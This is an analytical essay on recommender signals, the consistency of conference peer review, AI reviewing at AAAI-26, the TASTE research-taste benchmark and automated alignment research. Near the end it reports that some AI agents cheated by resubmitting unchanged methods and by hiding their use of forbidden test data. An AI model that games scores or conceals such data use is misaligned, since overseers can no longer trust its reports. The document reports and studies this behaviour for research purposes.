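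Replies may explain part of this. Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched people's values, but replies were only weakly related to them, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs. Replies made up 6.8% of the actions recorded, yet in the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore be shown more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation experimentally, and their data on people's own actions came from only 149 participants. People's broad values also don't fully determine what they want to read, since a person who cares about nature may not want to read about it every day.

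### What satisfaction surveys add

Platforms can ask people directly what they value. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual posts or videos. YouTube says its recommendations are based partly on satisfaction surveys. It has asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counted watch time as "valued" only for videos rated four or five.

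Very few viewers answer satisfaction surveys. The Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views, and viewers respond to fewer than 2% of those surveys, which gives fewer than 100 answers per million views (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). Platforms therefore train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. In ordinary training, the few answers would have almost no influence beside millions of clicks, so Kuaishou gives them separate parameters in the model. It then trains the main ranking model to place videos that satisfied people above videos that did not.

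This is close to the 2018 plan of predicting a few slow judgments from many quick ones, on a far larger scale. But the judgment being predicted is now a single tap. Kuaishou's survey can appear after seven seconds of viewing, when a student watching a lecture can't yet know about an error 40 minutes in.

Even these quick answers are hard to predict. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports more recent progress, using a survey that asks viewers how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's older rules marked a video as a good match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. When a model trained on the survey did so, they agreed 63.2% of the time. The model also found 66.1%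 of the good matches, compared with 45.4% for the older rules.

Meta tested the new ranking on more than 10 million people. High survey ratings became 5.4% more common and low ones 6.8% less common, while engagement rose by 5.2%. These results suggest that the old ranking could have been better for both satisfaction and engagement. They don't show what Meta would do if a change made viewers happier but led them to watch less.

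The people who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Meta gives more weight to answers from groups that seldom respond, which corrects for differences it can measure, such as how often someone uses the app, but not for mood. A platform also has no answers about videos it never showed, just as a court has no record of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The archive seminar could stay at the bottom because the people who might have praised it never saw it.

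Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Workshop participants said that people respond differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. "Worth your time" was a standard so easily met that it hardly separated good posts from very good ones. YouTube once used a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three other positive ratings in between. Cunningham and colleagues add that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies demoting content it already wanted to demote.

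A company may also choose the question that best serves its own aims. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three questions, each with about 60,000 to 76,000 answers from 18 countries. They favoured asking people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, because the answers best predicted whether people came back the next day. Answers to this question had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about whether a video was worth the viewer's time, and 0.58 with answers about whether it matched the viewer's interests, so the questions overlap but don't measure the same thing.

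In the two-selves model, returning to an app is a better sign that the user values it than a long session is, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But returning shows only that the expected benefit is above zero, not how large it is. Real people also open apps out of habit, which the model leaves out.

### Language models that read the item

Systems that learn from clicks and surveys need people to try an item first, but a language model can read the transcript of a lecture nobody has watched. It can also take instructions in plain words. The student could write: "My thesis is about village factories in the 1980s. Skip introductions, and leave out lectures that give no sources." A model with web search could then look up a lecturer's main claims, which would address the lack of information. Another user could ask it to leave out angry political posts "even if I keep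 clicking on them", which would help with self-control.

The workshop's participants discussed this possibility in 2024 and were unsure whether people would write such instructions. On most platforms, only a few percent of users use any existing control other than following accounts. Meta found that 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left the likes hidden when that was the default. The popularity of chatbots since then suggests that people will write full sentences when they have a definite request, as the student does, but someone opening a video app to relax may not.

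Language models can already label some features of a tweet well enough to stand in for readers. Milli and colleagues repeated their analysis using GPT-4's judgements of the emotions and hostility in each tweet, based on its text alone, and got broadly the same results as with the readers' labels. But recognising that a tweet is angry is a different task from predicting whether a particular person would be glad to have read it.

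A newer kind of model also does not by itself change what the system predicts. X ranks posts with a network adapted from its language model Grok, and says it has removed almost all the hand-written rules. The network predicts a user's next likes, replies and shares from their past ones. It may predict these better than the old system did, but it would still rank the dramatic lecture above the seminar if more people were going to share the lecture.

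Developers could instead ask a language model to predict the student's considered judgment, but it may predict one that is merely plausible. If it is told that the user is a graduate student in Chinese history, it may choose the lectures people would expect such a student to admire, usually famous ones by well-known professors. In earlier experiments, model jurors with assigned political backgrounds may only have acted out stereotypes, and GPT-4o's simulated patients behaved much more alike than real people did. The public reviews in a model's training data also come from people who chose to write them, and few of them will have spent five hours checking sources.

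A model that accurately predicts old star ratings may still be unable to recommend books a reader would value on reflection. Its training data may include reviews of a well-known book, just as a verdict predictor's may include the judgment. Most ratings also depend heavily on how good or popular the book is, so a model can score well without any information about the individual reader.

A language model would probably work from a short list, because checking the facts in thousands of lectures for every request would take far too long. According to the developer's reading of X's code, the system there gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 and shows 35. If an engagement-based system draws up the short list, the seminar may never reach the language model.

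### Recommending a paper to one reader

A research paper can be good but of little use to a particular reader. Suppose a new paper describes a careful method for measuring calibration. Ana needs this method for a triage tool she is building, so after a close reading she rates the paper 9 out of 10 for usefulness. Ben wrote an earlier paper on the same method and rates it 3. Both may agree that the work is sound. A system that predicts 6 for both gets the average right but doesn't help either of them decide whether to read the paper.

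A fair test would have the model predict which of two readers will value a paper more, or which of two equally good papers one reader will value more. The researchers would collect each reader's first impression from the title and abstract, then a rating after careful reading. To be worth consulting, the model would have to predict the later rating better than the first impression does. It should also do better than a colleague who knows the reader's current project, because such a colleague has more to go on than a job title.

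Such ratings are hard to collect, as the 2018 project found. A careful reading takes hours, and few people will do it for somebody else's experiment. But some of this work can be shared. Ana and Ben can use the same check of a paper's calculations or a lecture's dates, because the answer is the same for both of them. If a five-hour check costs $250 and 1,000 students are considering the lecture, the check costs 25 cents per student. Relevance to a thesis has to be judged separately for each person, but a few questions about the thesis may be enough.

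A language model can help with both parts if it keeps them separate. It can use an expert's check of the paper, or check it itself, and ask Ana what she is working on. A single personalised score would hide whether a low rating meant that the paper was wrong or that she already knew its contents. If the model wrongly assumed that she knew the contents, she could correct it in a sentence, but she might never discover that it had wrongly judged the paper to be incorrect.

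### Whether reflective answers deserve more trust

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say. People have nothing at stake when they answer a survey, so their answers may not predict their behaviour. They may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, or describe the person they would like to be. Someone who asks for documentaries and then watches comedies every night may really prefer comedies. A system that kept recommending documentaries to them would be annoying, and perhaps patronising.

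Survey answers depend on how the questions are worded, which supports this objection. So does the third feed in the Twitter audit, which left out political opponents because people said they didn't want them. Milli and colleagues suggest that preferring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate choice, so reflection may not always lead people towards content that is good for public debate.

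One reply is that behaviour over a longer period sometimes agrees with the reflective answer. The workshop report gives two examples about content quality. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and grown. Facebook removed some of its quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years. An economist who inferred people's preferences from the first month alone would have been wrong, even judging by their own later behaviour.

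This evidence is limited because it comes from companies and measures whether people keep using a product, which they can do for years and still regret. The examples do show that "what people do" has no single meaning, since a platform has to decide whether to measure the next click or continued use over the next two years.

A recommender can use both clicks and stated preferences. Clicks help show what interests someone, and Milli and colleagues propose giving stated preferences more influence. Designers can test how much influence they deserve case by case. The student could rate a lecture on the day and again after finishing the chapter that uses it. If the second rating is lower because the student has found a mistake in the sources, the system should learn from the second. If the ratings go up and down when the student has learned nothing new, they are mostly noise, and more reflection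 of the same kind will not make them a better guide.

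## Judging research papers and proposals

A conference has to make one decision about each paper, even when two careful readers would value it as differently as Ana and Ben did. Usually nobody learns whether the decision was right, so a developer who wants a model to help has little to compare its output with except the opinions of experts. The NeurIPS conference has twice measured how much those opinions differ.

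### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the conference's program chairs picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two separate committees. Their later account, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), explains that they split the reviewers at random and divided the senior members by hand, so that both committees covered the same subjects. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. This estimate is rough because the sample was small. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) puts the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept at 38% to 64%, compared with 25% if committees chose at random.

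*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2021, when the conference was several times larger. The two committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and rerunning the review would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. The conference's growth had therefore not made decisions much more arbitrary, but the researchers warn that accepting a smaller share of papers would.

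Two committees can disagree on only 23% of papers and still each reject half of the papers the other accepts. Suppose there are 1,000 papers and each committee accepts 230. If they disagree on 230 papers, each accepts 115 that the other rejects, which is half of its list. They agree on the remaining 77% mainly because they reject the same weak papers. A program that rejected every paper would also match each committee's decisions on 77% of papers.

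This disagreement limits how well any model can predict one committee. If a committee would accept a paper with probability p, two independent committees disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). A model that knows p should predict the likelier decision, and it will be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The best possible score depends on how p varies between papers:

- If 540 of the 1,000 papers have no chance and the other 460 are a coin toss, the committees disagree on 230. A perfect model gets 540 + 230 = 770 right, no more than the program that rejects everything.
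- If every paper has either a 13% or an 87% chance, the committees again disagree on about 23%, but a perfect model is right 87% of the time.

Other mixtures with the same rate of disagreement give figures between 77% and 87%. If a model matched 95% of a committee's decisions, the most likely explanation would be a data leak, as with the verdict predictors that learned from the text of judgments.

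Predicting a single reviewer's judgment is even harder than predicting a committee's, because a committee combines the views of at least three reviewers. The 2014 chairs estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. If they were right, a model that reads only the paper can explain at most the other half, however intelligent it is.

### AI reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI, another large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one AI review as well as at least two human ones. The AI system examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test a calculation and search the web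 for earlier work, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so the pilot cannot show how often a model would have agreed with a committee. Authors and committee members gave 5,834 survey responses, rating AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was for finding technical errors, where the AI reviews scored 0.67 higher. The AI reviews did worse on overemphasising minor issues and on making their own technical errors. Respondents knew which review came from the AI, and people with strong opinions about it may have been more likely to answer.

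Committee members mostly saw AI and human reviews as complementary. Almost half (46.6%) agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation of the paper. In the written comments, the most frequent complaint specific to the pilot was that the AI judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly.

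Biswas and colleagues also tested reviews on known flaws. They had a model insert 783 flaws into papers from the previous year's conference, one flaw per copy, and checked whether the review of each copy identified the flaw. The table compares the full system with a model given the same task in a single prompt.

| Kind of flaw | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% |
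| Experiments | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% |

The system missed about a quarter of the planted errors in correctness and more than half of those in significance. The stage devoted to significance flaws found 53.2% of them, but the final review left some of these out. No human reviewers read the altered papers, so the figures don't show whether people would have caught more. A second model decided whether each review had found the flaw, and the reported scores don't count false alarms.

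### Errors can be checked, importance cannot

If a proof divides by a number that could be zero, a reviewer can point to the line and anyone can check it. A model that finds such errors is useful even if no human reviewer would have noticed them, because people can judge its findings by checking the proof instead of comparing them with reviewers' opinions.

A reviewer who rates a paper as important is predicting what other researchers will do with it, and the evidence takes years to arrive. Even then, the usual measure is the number of citations, which is indirect because it also rises when a paper offers a convenient dataset or makes a mistake that many others correct. Seven years after the 2014 experiment, the chairs found no correlation between the reviewers' scores for accepted papers and their citation counts. They did find a correlation for rejected papers, so the reviewers seem to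 have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

*TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) gave models summaries of papers and asked which would collect citations faster. The models did poorly at this forecast too, but the researchers suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure of whether a project was worth doing. A developer could instead ask experts which project they would choose, and accept that the experts may be wrong.

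### How TASTE obtained its labels

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) took that approach to AI safety research. In their test, a model sees two proposals and has to say which one an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and each proposal was for a project that would take two people about four months. Most of the questions came from 93 proposals by human researchers.

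Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals. They first worked alone for about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about four minutes per proposal and revised their scores. The total of about ten minutes per proposal is not much longer than the eight minutes participants had for a political claim in the 2018 project.

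Before the discussions, two researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A benchmark built from those preferences would have been almost useless because, by the reasoning used for the committees, a perfect model could have matched at most about 62% of them. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But Baig and colleagues found that agreement reached 68% for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion.

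The final dataset has 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. In each pair, the same researcher scored both proposals with strong confidence and at least two points apart. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs, a limit added because one had appeared in 40. Every label is one person's opinion, and one of the ten researchers supplied 38 of them.

To estimate how well a human would do, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. The scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time. The two proposals in a pair often had different readers, so Baig and colleagues had to compare one person's score of 3 with another person's 4, which probably lowers the figure. When one of these researchers had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs. The 77% may also be too high, because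 Baig and colleagues justified their filters by the agreement these produced in the same small dataset.

### What 92 pairs can show

The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs. Other models that were among the strongest at general tasks, including Claude Opus 5 (51%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (48%), did no better than guessing. The lowest score was 41%.

The uncertainty of such a score follows from the number of pairs. If n is the number of pairs and p the share a model gets right, the standard error is:

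SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/92) ≈ 0.051

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so Fable 5's true rate could be from 50% to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the pairs as independent even though some proposals appear in ten of them. The top score among many models also tends to overstate that model's true rate. If 19 people each guessed all 92 answers by tossing a coin, the best score would average about 60%.

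Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just lucky. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. But the researchers tried many models, settings and subsets, so some results would look good by chance, and the ranking of the models is close to meaningless.

The 17-point gap between the best model and the researchers is more convincing, because it is about two and a half times its standard error. But it depends heavily on a few proposals. Without the four that appear most often, 52 pairs remain. On those, the researchers' estimated agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, an eight-point gap that could easily be due to chance.

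Newer models did not consistently do better than older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, while all three versions of GPT-5.6, released by OpenAI in July 2026, scored 48%. There were too few pairs to conclude that models are getting worse at judging research, but there is no clear sign that their progress in mathematics and programming over the same months helped them predict these researchers' preferences.

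### Poor judgment or weak labels

Other researchers matched the labels 77% of the time, so the labels are not just noise. They reflect something experts share that most models fail to reproduce. Disputed labels don't explain the low scores either. Even on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores supported the label, Fable 5 reached only 64%, and Kimi K3, the runner-up overall, reached 57%.

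Some of the models' errors have little to do with judging research. The researchers and the models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, but the models often did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models' scores rose by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question. Some models also changed their estimates substantially when the order of the two proposals changed.

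Researchers tended to prefer the proposals that those five models rated as more novel, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51. Yet the models' own choices had little or no relationship with novelty. The models could apparently detect a quality that the researchers valued, but did not give it the same weight. A developer could correct that with a better instruction, but whether novelty deserves so much weight is a matter of opinion.

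The recorded discussions also help to show what the labels measure. A model sorted 129 disagreements between the researchers by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
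| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, gaps in knowledge and confusing text account for about a third of disagreements between researchers, and more time or better writing could remove many of these. Disagreements about what an experiment would show are harder to resolve because somebody would have to run it. When researchers weigh novelty and feasibility differently, there may be no right answer, and a model could only learn whose weights to use.

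*TASTE* also appeared on LessWrong, where a commenter doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. This is a fair objection to treating the labels as ground truth. Ten people recruited through two safety organisations may also follow the same research fashions, in which case they would agree with one another and still choose the wrong projects. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that most of the tested models cannot stand in for these researchers, but almost no evidence about whether the models' choices would lead to worse research.

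In a small trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with a model, chose the best two themselves and submitted them anonymously to a real selection process alongside human ones. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Two proposals are weak evidence, but the higher-ranked one suggests that a model can write a respectable proposal if people pick it out from many weaker ones.

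### When the goal can be measured

Models have done much better at safety research where a test can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of AI agents to work on ten known faults of language models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and giving in to requests meant to get round safety rules. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier work, proposed ways to train the fault out of a small model, and tried them. Each attempt took about half an hour of training, and the agents continued for up to 48 hours.

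Each fault had three to five tests. A method's result on one test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test, which is zero if a method closes none of the gap on even one test. An agent therefore could not succeed by doing well only on the easiest test, as models can when a rubric adds up points. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a further test that the agents never saw.

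For comparison, 28 human safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct contest. The human researchers could not see how their idea performed and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, and choosing the best score favours luck as well as good methods. Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 runs because agents had tried to cheat, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score or by hiding that they had used forbidden test data.

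The agents succeeded without knowing in advance which idea was best, because they could try 150 and keep the winner. A researcher choosing between the proposals in TASTE has to decide before anyone does the work. Carrying out 150 such projects, each with two people working for four months, would take 100 person-years, and there would still be no agreed score for picking the winner.

Before the agents started, people had also decided which faults mattered and which tests represented them. If a test for deception had measured something trivial, the agents would have improved that just as efficiently. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose the tests, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

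*TasteVal* (2026) describes a way to test one part of research judgment, choosing which experiments to run. At least two experts attempt each task after reading about the field for 4 to 16 hours. They have a fixed computing budget and time limit, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, so their programming skill should matter less than their choice of experiments. Models are compared with the best human attempt, which is a stricter standard than the average expert's result. Scoring what people and models achieve avoids the weak labels in TASTE, but it works only for questions that an experiment can answer within the time limit, and it cannot show which of those questions were worth asking.
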